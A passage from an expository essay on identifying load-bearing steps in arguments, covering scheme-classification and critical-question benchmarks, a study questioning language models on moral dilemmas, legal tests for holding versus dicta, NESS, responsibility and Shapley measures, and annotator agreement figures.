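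Current models probably do better on Kialo, but the 2026 results are hard to compare with these. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes scheme classification among its 46 tasks. The larger of two DeepSeek-R1 models averaged only 0.292 without examples on the five reasoning tasks, which include scheme classification.

The highest recent scores come from Touché (2026), a research competition that replaced Walton's list with two simpler choices. Systems had to decide whether an argument's goal was epistemic (what to believe) or practical (what to do), and whether its basis was internal or external. The best system scored 0.976 with additional data fields and 0.716 without them. The additional fields probably revealed much of the answer, since even a simple word-frequency program scored 0.880 with them. Without them, the best overall system scored only 0.182 on arguments with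 an external basis, but the published figures suggest that the test had just five such arguments. The categories are also too broad to produce good critical questions, since the sleep and bus arguments would both count as practical.

A reader can recognize an argument's scheme without knowing whether it has been used well. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, compare an argument about the climate that cites a climatologist with one that cites a talk-show host. Both use the appeal-to-expert scheme, but only the argument citing the climatologist holds up when we ask about the source's expertise.

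A classifier trained to detect eight kinds of fallacy in online comments wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound arguments in the original test set. It flagged 58.9% of the new sound arguments that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote using the same schemes as the fallacies. Gemini also wrote arguments on the same topics with different schemes. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new scheme, so its labels evidently depended on the scheme and not the topic. Three language models that had never trained on the test collections showed the same pattern.

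This is good evidence that systems can learn to label an argument's scheme without learning the harder part of the procedure, which is answering the critical questions that go with that scheme. A reader needs those answers to work out which steps matter.

### Generating critical questions by machine

Calvo Figueras and Agerri's 2024 paper compared questions made from Walton's templates with questions that language models wrote freely. The template questions were mostly about relations between premises, while the models' questions were more often about evidence. Template questions seem better suited to finding load-bearing steps, because "What is the evidence for this?" applies to both the 1974 date and the effect of a later start, so it doesn't help show which one the conclusion depends on. But template questions take more work, and the researchers had to correct 39% of them by hand.

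The 2025 benchmark contains 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with nearly 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers marked a question as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Eleven language models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with about 57% of its questions rated useful on average across three automatic scoring methods.

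*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams worked on the same 34 passages. The best score rose to 67.6%, compared with 52.9% for the better of the organizers' two baselines. The winning system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), had GPT-4o write eight questions for each passage, half of them based on schemes, and then choose the best three. Three of the top four teams found that schemes made the questions more useful, although schemes also made them more repetitive.

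Language models were much worse at judging which questions were useful. In the benchmark paper, the agreement between people and models that labelled questions directly was never above 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human annotators reached 0.54. These models were older too, but the result matters because finding the load-bearing steps requires knowing which answers would change the conclusion, and a long list of reasonable questions doesn't show that.

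### Questioning models about moral dilemmas

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, applied schemes to language models' own arguments. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. Their protocol has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning before the verdict from the justification that the user sees.
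2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the most prominent scheme in each text. It chooses from 13 schemes, with about 45 more in reserve, and rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model that wrote the text answers those questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the answers. They judge whether the claims are acceptable and relevant and give sufficient grounds for the conclusion, both for each question and for the defence as a whole.

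Two judges each scored two texts per dilemma from each of nine models, which would have given 7,200 sets of scores. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which removed 400 sets, and refusals and technical errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reasoning text was only a summary provided by the company.

A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any criterion, and 18.2% of defences did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the failure rates of the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. The answers were almost always relevant, and those that failed mostly did so because they gave insufficient grounds.

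Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, but they used words like "might" and "perhaps" more often. The models contradicted themselves or abandoned their position in only 2.1% of cells. They usually narrowed their claims under questioning. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't show whether a model was right to narrow its claims. Doing so may often be right on a dilemma with no clear answer, so Claude's high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean it reasons badly.

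In 89.6% of cases, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the rest. Two judges who each marked a random 18% of defences as failed would agree about 70% of the time, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks.

Defences of the reasoning scored slightly higher than defences of the justification, by at most 0.037 on any criterion, each scored from 0 to 1. Some of the gap may be because the models had both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending their justification.

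The eight models with readable reasoning used the same argument scheme in their reasoning and their justification on 58% to 80% of dilemmas. The most common scheme was value-based practical reasoning, in which a value supports the goal, at about 72% of reasoning texts and 67% of justifications. Argument from consequences rose from about 8% of reasoning texts to 16% of justifications. Henselmans and colleagues think models recast their arguments in a form that is easier to defend in a short public answer.

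### How much of the scheme change is noise

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned every scheme label, and the 89.6% agreement applies to failed defences, not scheme labels. Henselmans and colleagues don't report labelling any text twice, so we can't tell how often the model would give the same text a different label.

A modest error rate in the judge's labels could produce figures like these. Suppose a model always used the same scheme in both texts, and the judge labelled each text correctly 89% of the time. If the errors were independent and never matched, the two labels would agree 0.89 × 0.89, or about 79%, of the time, which is the figure for Qwen 3.6 Plus. An accuracy of 76% would give Llama 3.3's 58%. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best accuracy on Kialo was 65%, with far fewer schemes to choose from.

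Errors could also hide real changes. If the judge tended to call everything value-based practical reasoning, many pairs would match even when the arguments differed. Two labels drawn at random in proportion to their overall shares would match about half the time.

However, random errors that affect both kinds of text equally can't explain the rise in arguments from consequences. The labels differed in about 28% of pairs on average, and this rise accounts for roughly 8 of those percentage points. So the texts probably do differ, but the argument may not have changed. For most models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification. A long text that discusses values, goals and outcomes could be labeled value-based practical reasoning, while a short version that keeps only the outcomes could be labeled an argument from consequences.

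Llama's figure is especially doubtful because the model often didn't follow the required format, and the software then treated its whole first response as reasoning. For all the models, using a second judge and labeling the same texts repeatedly would show how much of the disagreement comes from the classifier. Without these checks, the results don't establish that models change their argument on 20% to 42% of dilemmas.

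### Why a good defence doesn't show what produced the verdict

The models answered the critical questions after giving their verdicts. A good answer shows that a model can defend the text in front of it, and it could perhaps defend another model's reasoning too. Lehrer's lawyer could answer every question about the complicated evidence, but believed the client innocent because of the cards.

Similarly, a model that recommends nine because the head teacher favours it may still give good answers about homework, buses and daylight for sport. Those answers would strengthen the case for nine and might well convince the governors, but they wouldn't show that the model would have recommended a different time without steps 2, 4 and 5.

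A failed defence doesn't show whether a model relied on an argument either, because the model may have relied on one that fails the first critical question. Finding the same scheme in the model's reasoning and its justification doesn't show this, since a model can copy the form of its reasoning into its justification whether or not that reasoning affected the verdict.

Henselmans and colleagues take the high scores as evidence against the idea that models only imitate moral argument and would fail when someone challenged particular steps. The scores support the claim that models can defend such steps, at least for these dilemmas. A useful control would be to give each model reasoning for the opposite verdict and ask it to defend it as its own. If the scores were just as high, that would show they measure skill at defending a text, regardless of what produced the verdict.

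## Testing an argument by removing or reversing a step

A reader can test a support map's predictions by changing a step and judging the argument again. Lawyers have done this for centuries to work out which parts of an old judgment bind later courts.

The binding part of a judgment is the ratio decidendi, Latin for the reason for deciding. Other remarks about the law are obiter dicta, things said in passing, which later courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow. American lawyers usually call the two parts holding and dicta. Judges often don't label them, and the difference can matter a lot. In 2025 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a woman sentenced to death after a trial that included irrelevant and inflammatory evidence about her sex life. As Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* explains, the issue was whether an earlier judgment's observation about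 the remedy for unfair evidence was holding or dicta.

### Wambaugh's test

The American law professor Eugene Wambaugh published a test for whether a court's decision depends on a proposition of law in *The Study of Cases*. *Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns, 2005) quotes it from the 1894 edition. The reader writes out the proposition carefully, inserts "a word reversing its meaning", and asks whether "the decision could have been the same" if the court had accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind. If so, the original proposition is dicta.

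Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor and sues the shop. The judge orders the shop to pay because shopkeepers must keep their floors safe for customers, and adds that they owe the same duty to burglars. If shopkeepers did not have to keep floors safe for customers, this customer would lose, so the duty to customers may be part of the ratio. The customer would still win if shopkeepers owed nothing to burglars, so the remark about burglars is dicta.

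Wambaugh offered the test to help beginners find out whether a case could involve a given proposition, so it is better at ruling propositions out than at proving that the decision rested on them.

### Reversing a step and omitting it

Other versions of the test remove the proposition instead of reversing it. In a 2001 case that Abramowicz and Stearns discuss, Judge Alex Kozinski asked whether the result would change "if either of the alternative holdings were removed".

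A much older English test covers both removing and reversing a step. *Ratio Decidendi* (Lücke, 1989) quotes Chief Justice Vaughan, who wrote in about 1673 that an opinion isn't judicial if the court could have given the same judgment "if no such, or a contrary, opinion had been broached". Whether an opinion was judicial mattered less in Vaughan's time. *Precedent in English Law* (Leggatt, 2024) notes that Vaughan thought judges should not follow an earlier judgment they believed was mistaken, and that English courts became strict about precedent only in the nineteenth century.

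Vaughan's two changes, omitting a remark and reversing it, can give different results. Suppose the customer slipped on a Sunday, and the judge remarked that the shopkeeper's duty applies on Sundays too. If the judge had left this out, the customer would still have won, because nobody had argued that the day mattered. But if the judge had said that the duty did not apply on Sundays, the customer would have lost. The remark is therefore dicta under the omission test but possibly part of the ratio under the reversal test.

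Reversal identifies what a decision assumes, even if the judge didn't write it down. It is therefore useful for testing unstated warrants, which can't be deleted because they aren't in the text. It could also turn every background assumption into law, so Wambaugh added that a case is no precedent for a proposition that was "neither consciously nor unconsciously in the mind of the court".

Reversing a step can also leave the result the same but change the reason for it. Abramowicz and Stearns consider a court that finds that a plaintiff has standing, meaning the right to bring the case, and then rejects the claim on its merits. If the plaintiff had no standing, the claim would fail anyway, so the finding is dicta under Wambaugh's test. But the court's actual reasoning depended on the finding, since it couldn't properly consider the merits without it. Abramowicz and Stearns think this kind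 of proposition has the strongest claim to be a holding among those that don't support the result.

The two changes also give different results for several steps in the school argument:

| Step | If the writer omits it | If it is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (81% answered the survey) | The reader doesn't know the response rate | Only 19% answered, so the 6.4 hours is doubtful |
| 4 (short sleep harms learning) | Many readers will supply it themselves | Short sleep does no harm, so the sleep argument fails |
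| 6 (a later bus run saves money) | There is one reason fewer for nine o'clock | The later run costs money, which is a reason against nine |
| 7 (parents can use the breakfast room) | The objection about parents stays unspoken | The objection stands |

Reversing step 6, as Dewar did with the assumptions in a plan, takes away a reason for nine o'clock and adds one against it. It can therefore defeat a conclusion that would still hold if the step were only removed.

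To reverse a step that contains a number, the reader has to choose and state a specific alternative, such as eight and a half hours of sleep instead of 6.4. The plain negation, "Pupils do not sleep 6.4 hours", is true if they sleep nine hours, which would defeat the sleep argument, but also if they sleep five, which would strengthen it.

### Decisions with two sufficient reasons

Wambaugh's test has a well-known problem with decisions that rest on more than one reason. If a judge gives two reasons and each is enough alone, the court could have reached the same decision after reversing either of them. Both reasons then count as dicta, and the case has no ratio. Omitting a reason instead of reversing it gives the same result, as Kozinski pointed out. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the table with a fifth leg in the centre is an example.

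The classic statement of the objection comes from *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest British court. According to XpertHR's *Jacobs v LCC*, a woman tripped on a protruding stopcock on council property. The Lords held that she was a licensee, someone with mere permission to be there, and not an invitee, and that the stopcock was not a public nuisance. Lord Simonds saw no justification for treating a judge's reason as obiter just because the judge had also given another. If the test were whether the decision would have been the same without the proposition, he said, "a case which ex facie [on its face] decided two things would decide nothing".

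Courts hold that both reasons count. The US Supreme Court took the same position as Lord Simonds in a case that Abramowicz and Stearns cite. Wambaugh was less sure, and thought a decision resting on several errors by a lower court had "some authority" on each but couldn't be the strongest kind of authority on any.

In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), Devlin J qualified the rule that when a judge gives two reasons for a decision, both are binding. A judge may mention a further reason without wanting it to bind anyone, perhaps because the judge isn't fully convinced by it and only wants to give later courts guidance. A later judge has to work out which the earlier judge meant by reading the language of the judgment, "and not by consulting his own preference".

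The same advice applies to reading ordinary arguments. If step 6 began "Incidentally, a later bus run would save money", that would be some evidence that the writer wasn't relying on it. But the wording shows only what the writer offered as a reason. A large saving would support step 8 even if the writer mentioned it as an afterthought.

Even under the rule that both reasons count, one of them can be wrong. In *Re Holmden's Settlement Trusts* (1966), Lord Denning said that if the House of Lords gave two reasons for a decision and later found one of them wrong, it could keep the right one and reject the other.

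Despite these cases, most jurisdictions still treat a statement of law as a holding only if it was necessary for the outcome, according to Tyler in the *University of Chicago Law Review*. Abramowicz and Stearns think this definition fails even when a court gives a single reason, because the court could nearly always have decided on some narrower ground. If that made the actual ground unnecessary, someone could change the law by thinking of a narrower ground and publishing it in an article. They prefer to ask whether the court actually decided the proposition, based it on the facts of the case, and used it to reach the judgment.

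Step 4 shows the same problem. It concerns teenagers who sleep under eight hours, but these pupils sleep 6.4, so a claim about teenagers who sleep under seven would have been enough. In that sense step 4 isn't necessary, but deleting it without putting a narrower claim in its place would still break the argument from sleep.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

One fix is to test a step as part of a group. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test to decide what caused an injury. A condition counts as a cause if it belongs to some set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without it.

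In the school argument, suppose that steps 2, 4 and 5 together would justify a nine o'clock start, and that step 6 alone would too. This is generous to the writer, but it gives a clear case of overdetermination. Deleting any one step leaves at least one of these two reasons intact, so the conclusion is still justified.

Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 pass the NESS test. The set {2, 4, 5} is sufficient but stops being sufficient if any member is removed, and step 6 is sufficient by itself. Step 1 fails. The set {1, 6} is sufficient, but it remains so without step 1. Steps 3 and 7 also fail, because under the supposition the survey result is already accepted and the objection about parents is too weak to matter. For a reader who would believe step 2 only because of the response rate, {2, 3, 4, 5} replaces {2, 4, 5}, and step 3 passes.

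The test applies only to steps the reader accepts, so if step 5 is false, steps 2 and 4 also fail it, as we'd expect of linked premises.

The NESS test has only a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't distinguish a step that is a conclusion's only support from one of ten redundant reasons.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a number. They count how many other things would have to change before the result depended directly on the one in question. If the smallest such number is *k*, its degree of responsibility is

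1/(1 + *k*).

Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. Halpern (2014) explains the measure in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* with a two-candidate election. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

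In the school argument, the conclusion depends on step 6 only if one of the sleep steps is removed. That is one change, so step 6 has responsibility 1/2. Steps 2, 4 and 5 also have responsibility 1/2, because the conclusion depends on each of them once step 6 is removed.

These numbers depend on a model of how the steps combine. Halpern's example is a forest fire with two possible causes, lightning and an arsonist's match. If either is enough, the fire's value (1 for a fire, 0 for none) is the maximum of the two causes' values. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is the minimum. The responsibility of the lightning is 1/2 in the first model and 1 in the second, although the lightning, the match and the fire are the same. The supposition about the school can be written the same way:

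step 8 = max(min(step 2, step 4, step 5), step 6).

Halpern considers it an advantage that people who disagree about a cause then have to argue about which model is better. The formula has the same advantage for the school argument, since anyone who doubts the figure of 1/2 can point to the part of the formula they reject.

Most readers would doubt the last part, because nobody has told them how much money the bus run would save. Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations someone considers possible. Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

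Suppose a governor thinks there is an even chance that the saving is large enough to justify the move on its own. If it is, all four steps have responsibility 1/2. If it isn't, the sleep steps have responsibility 1 and step 6 has 0. On average, each sleep step gets 3/4 and step 6 gets 1/4. These averages seem a fairer description of the argument as written, but they will change once somebody finds out the price of the buses.

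Halpern has since adapted the responsibility measure to two other definitions of cause, according to *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022). Results can differ between the definitions in more complicated cases, but each of the four steps here has a responsibility of 1/2 under all of them.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide credit for a joint result among its contributors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for games in which players work together and share what they win. Here they divide credit among the steps of an argument for making a sufficient case for the conclusion.

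Imagine adding the steps to an empty page one at a time, in random order. The step that first makes the case sufficient gets all the credit for that order. A step's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. As a formula, for *n* steps,

φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of steps that doesn't include step *i*, and *s* is the number of steps in *S*. The value *v* is 1 if a set is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The fraction with factorials is the chance that exactly the steps in *S* come before step *i*.

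Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 can appear in 24 orders. Step 6 completes the case unless all three sleep steps come before it. That happens in six orders, so step 6 gets the credit in the other 18 and has a value of 18/24, or 3/4. In those six orders, the credit goes to whichever sleep step comes third. Each sleep step comes third in two of them, so each has a value of 2/24, or 1/12. Steps 1, 3 and 7 never complete the case, and adding them to the calculation would not change the other values.

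| Step | Does deleting it alone defeat step 8? | NESS | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 6 | No | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1, 3, 7 | No | No | 0 | 0 |

### Why the measures differ

Deleting a single step shows whether the conclusion still holds without it. The NESS test shows whether the step belongs to any minimal set of steps that is sufficient for the conclusion. Responsibility measures how many other steps would have to be removed before the conclusion depended on this one. Shapley values divide the credit for the conclusion among the steps, with the shares adding up to 1.

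Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, as shares of credit would. In the 11–0 election, the eleven degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6, while the Shapley values are 1/11 each and add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, each of the six majority voters has responsibility 1 because all six votes were needed, but a Shapley value of 1/6 because the six voters share the credit.

The supposition makes the two reasons equally good, since each is enough, so the 3/4 doesn't show that the bus saving is a better reason than sleep. Step 6 gets more credit because it supports the conclusion without any other step. Shapley values also depend on how someone divides the text into steps. If steps 4 and 5 were a single step, the argument would have three relevant steps, and step 6 would get 2/3 instead of 3/4. The total credit for sleep would rise from 1/4 to 1/3, though the text would be the same.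 The responsibilities would still be 1/2.

For a critic, the most useful result is probably still the one from the support map, that defeating the conclusion requires defeating both step 6 and any one of the sleep steps. NESS is enough for someone who only wants to separate the load-bearing steps from background. Responsibility is useful for spotting that a step has a substitute, and Shapley values make sense only when someone needs to divide credit.

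All three repairs require judgements about combinations of steps. Seven steps have 128 combinations, including the full set and the empty one, and 20 steps have more than a million. Starting from a support map reduces the work. The same problem with spare reasons arises in experiments that delete steps from a model's reasoning.

### Support that comes in degrees

So far each set of steps has either been enough to support the conclusion or not. A more realistic approach is to compare the probability of the conclusion with and without a step. For a recommendation like step 8, this could be the probability that nine o'clock is the better starting time.

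Suppose a governor would give these probabilities:

| Reasons the governor accepts | Probability that nine is better |
|---|---|
| Sleep and buses | 0.9 |
| Sleep only | 0.8 |
| Buses only | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.3 |

To keep the example simple, assume that the sleep argument adds nothing unless the governor accepts all three of its steps. Rejecting step 6 then lowers the probability by 0.1, and rejecting any one sleep step lowers it by 0.3. Whether a step is necessary depends on how sure the governor has to be before voting for the change:

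| Probability the governor requires | Steps whose rejection alone defeats the conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 0.85 | 2, 4, 5 and 6 |

The first row is the earlier overdetermined case. The other two rows use the same evidence and probabilities, but a more cautious governor's decision depends on more of the steps.

Shapley values also work with probabilities. Together, the two reasons raise the probability by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. Step 6 adds 0.3 in the three quarters of orders where it comes before the sleep argument is complete, and 0.1 in the rest, for an average of 0.25. The sleep steps share the remaining 0.35, or about 0.12 each. The sleep argument therefore gets more credit than the buses, whereas it got only a quarter of the credit when we counted each reason as sufficient. Treating support as all or nothing hid the fact that this governor finds the sleep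 argument more convincing.

Probabilities also explain why omission and reversal disagree. A reader who doesn't see a step still has some opinion about whether it is true. If *E* is the step and *C* is the conclusion, the probability of *C* for that reader is an average:

P(*C*) = P(*E*) × P(*C* if *E* is true) + P(*E* is false) × P(*C* if *E* is false).

Step 4 is the claim that short sleep harms learning. The governor gives the conclusion a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so reversing the step lowers the probability by 0.3. If the governor was already 90% sure of the claim, omitting the step gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.87, a drop of only 0.03. If the governor was 50% sure, omitting it gives 0.75, a drop of 0.15. In general, the drop from omission is the drop from reversal multiplied by the probability the reader already gave to the step being false.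 An omission test will therefore give low scores to steps that everyone already believes, even if the conclusion depends heavily on them.

A reader who is already certain of a step loses nothing when the writer omits it. Clark Glymour raised a version of this problem in 1980, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. A fact that someone already knows for certain can't raise the probability of anything for them, yet it may still be excellent evidence. Reversing the step avoids the problem only by having the reader imagine that the fact is false, and people may imagine that in different ways.

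The size of a drop in the conclusion's probability can also be misleading. Drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and from 0.99 to 0.89 are both 0.1, but the second makes the conclusion 11 times as likely to be wrong. Anyone comparing steps across several arguments should report the probabilities before and after, as well as the difference.

Getting the probabilities is harder. Records sometimes help. If 40 schools had moved their start to nine and pupils slept longer at 34 of them, 0.85 would be a reasonable first estimate of the probability that pupils would sleep longer here, before allowing for differences between the schools. But no records show how often nine o'clock is the better starting time, because that depends partly on what a school should care about. The probabilities for the conclusion itself have to come from people's judgements, or from a language model's estimates of those judgements.

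Readers can reasonably give different numbers. A sleep researcher may already be sure of step 4, while a bus company manager may know that the saving in step 6 is tiny. The governor who puts parents' working hours first might still give the conclusion 0.3. A removal test can help these readers find which step they disagree about, but it can't give them all the same answer about which steps are load-bearing.

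## How far human annotators agree

The result of a removal test depends on who is judging, so it matters how often careful readers agree. Argument mining researchers have measured agreement on related tasks by having several people label the same text independently and comparing their labels.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators go through the same 100 steps and mark each one as load-bearing or not:

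| | Second says yes | Second says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says yes | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| First says no | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They give the same answer for 85 steps. But both say no most of the time, so they would often match even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*).

*Po* is the observed agreement, 0.85. *Pe* is the agreement expected by chance, which is the probability that both annotators say yes (0.18 × 0.17) plus the probability that both say no (0.82 × 0.83), or about 0.71. Kappa is therefore about 0.48. If each annotator had said yes to half the steps, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

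Kappa is low here because the label is rare, but it fairly reflects how often the annotators disagreed about which steps were load-bearing. At least one annotator marked 25 steps, and both marked only 10 of those. Most of the 85% raw agreement comes from steps that neither marked.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *Do* / *De*.

Here *Do* is the observed disagreement, 0.15, and *De* is the disagreement expected by chance, about 0.29, so alpha is also about 0.48. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. A version called unitized alpha (α_U) also counts disagreement about where a labelled stretch of text begins and ends. Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but works with more than two annotators.

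All these coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Ranking the annotators* (Peldszus and Stede, 2013) cites a scale of Krippendorff's on which 0.8 or more is reliable and 0.67 to 0.8 is marginally reliable. It also cites a more generous scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate. Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

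### Finding the parts of an argument and linking them

Student essays have received the most attention. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) had three people independently label 80 of their 402 essays. One had worked on an earlier version of the project, and the other two learned the task by reading 31 pages of guidelines. All three marked each essay's major claim (the writer's overall position), the claims for or against it, and the premises for each claim. Then they linked every premise to whatever it supported or attacked.

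*A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) and *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025), which covers 226 Chinese essays, report annotator agreement on similar tasks.

| Essays | Finding the parts | Linking them |
|---|---|---|
| Stab and Gurevych, three annotators | Fleiss' κ: major claims 0.88, premises 0.83, claims 0.64 | Fleiss' κ: support 0.71, attack 0.74 |
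| *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*, three annotators | α 0.81 | α 0.58 |
| *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* | Cohen's κ 0.95, for boundaries only | Cohen's κ 0.68 |

In the second and third rows, people agreed less about the links than about the parts. In the first row, claims were the hardest to agree on. When one of Stab and Gurevych's annotators labelled a sentence as a claim, another called it a premise 31% of the time. One reason was that annotators often did not split sentences that contained both a claim and a premise.

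Agreement on support links follows the same pattern as in the example with 100 steps. The annotators agreed on whether one part supported the other in 92% of 4,922 pairs. But when one annotator saw support, another saw no link at all 39% of the time. The high raw agreement came mostly from pairs that were obviously unrelated.

Agreement can be much lower in other kinds of writing. *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020) reports an alpha of 0.55 for claims and 0.51 for premises, falling to 0.44 and 0.48 when the measure also covered their boundaries. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, Habernal and Gurevych applied an adapted version of Toulmin's model to web texts about education. After two training sessions and about 35 hours of work each, their three annotators reached an α_U of 0.60 on comments and forum posts but only 0.09 on blog posts and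 news articles. The 0.09 is only a rough estimate because it comes from no more than 16 documents.

Agreement also varied widely by topic. Across all text types, α_U was 0.68 for arguments about prayer in schools and 0.08 for arguments about teaching children with special needs in ordinary classes. Among the comments, longer texts had clearly lower agreement.

Annotators found it especially difficult to agree on replies to objections. When one annotator labelled some words as a refutation, another chose the same label only 13% of the time and left the words out of the argument 40% of the time. Step 7 of the school argument replies to an objection that the writer never states, so annotators would probably disagree about it more than about any other step.

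### What training changes

Peldszus and Stede gave 26 students 23 short German texts of five segments each. The students had a five-minute introduction, half an hour with the guidelines, and about 45 minutes to diagram all the texts. Their agreement on the complete diagrams, which showed each segment's role and what it was attached to, was 0.38 by Fleiss' kappa.

Peldszus and Stede (2016) report in *An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts* that three experts did far better, with a kappa of 0.83, and conclude that trained people can do the task reliably. But two of the experts had written the guidelines. The figure is therefore good evidence that people who already share an understanding of the method can apply it consistently, and weaker evidence that others could learn it from the guidelines.

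Some of the students did the task badly. A few nearly always chose the first segment as the main claim, even where the wording suggested a later one. Peldszus and Stede ranked the students by how well they identified the main claim, and the top six had a kappa of 0.69 for the complete diagrams. This is a sensible way to screen annotators, because selecting people who agreed with each other about the links would raise kappa whether or not the labels improved.

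Training also improved agreement on discourse relations. Among professional annotators working with 16 rhetorical relations, kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.82 after extensive training, according to figures that Peldszus and Stede cite from Carlson and colleagues.

Load-bearing steps were easier to identify in the short German texts than in ordinary prose. When Peldszus and Stede later collected more texts, they asked the writers to make every segment relevant to the argument and removed segments that weren't. Their annotators therefore never had to decide whether a sentence like step 1, about 1974, was part of the argument.

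When two experts sorted the segments of 21 German newspaper commentaries into groups such as main claim, supporting material and background, their kappa was only 0.55, although they had written the guidelines themselves. Confusion between background and the author's own case lowered agreement the most. This is discouraging, because anyone looking for load-bearing steps must first separate background from support.

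### Linked premises, schemes and unstated premises

There is little evidence on whether people can tell linked support from convergent support. The 26 students also marked whether a segment worked only in combination with another. Their kappa for this was 0.46, slightly lower than the 0.49 for choosing which segment or relation the segment was attached to. The three experts reached 0.90, but again on short texts written for the purpose. In the full collection of 112 texts, only 21 of 576 segments are linked premises. Stab and Gurevych left the distinction out of their essay annotations because it is often ambiguous and someone could add it later.

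So a reader can't assume other people would group steps 2, 4 and 5 together, even though the argument from sleep clearly needs all three.

Annotators have agreed on which scheme an argument uses more than the number of schemes might suggest. Those who labeled the US2016 election debates followed a decision tree through Walton's list of 60 schemes and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. They used 38 of the schemes on 505 arguments. Habernal and Gurevych cite a study of Wikipedia discussions in which annotators used 17 schemes and reached only 0.48. The decision tree may explain part of the difference, but the texts and the lists of schemes also differed.

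Filling in a scheme's slots is easier than choosing the scheme. Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two annotators copy or write the text for 174 slots, such as the cause and the effect in an argument from cause to effect, and report agreement of 0.88. However, both annotators gave up on nine arguments because they couldn't see how the statements fitted the scheme an earlier annotator had chosen, which suggests that some of the original labels were doubtful.

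Researchers have mostly not measured whether annotators agree on what an unstated premise is. Pastor and Oostdijk, in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, had at least three people label each of 1,482 tweets and found an alpha of 0.52 for whether a tweet leaves part of its argument unstated. This doesn't show whether two people who said yes would supply the same missing part.

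Their survey of earlier collections shows the same gap. One well-known collection of missing warrants includes agreement figures for the writer's stance and for which words give the reasons, but not for the warrants. In another, annotators wrote the premises connecting pairs of claims in their own words, and their answers shared only 32% of their words. This low overlap doesn't prove that they disagreed, since people can express one idea in different words, which makes agreement on free text hard to measure.

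*LPAttack* (Mim, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) avoided some of this difficulty. Its annotators described how one debating speech attacks another by choosing from a fixed set of relations and filling the slots with words from the speeches. Two annotators reached moderate agreement. The method makes answers easy to compare, but it wouldn't work for the warrant of the school argument, since no words in the text express it.

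### Which comparisons are sound

A coefficient depends on much more than the difficulty of the task, so ranking these coefficients does not rank the tasks by difficulty. Schemes, at 0.72, are not necessarily easier than links, at 0.58.

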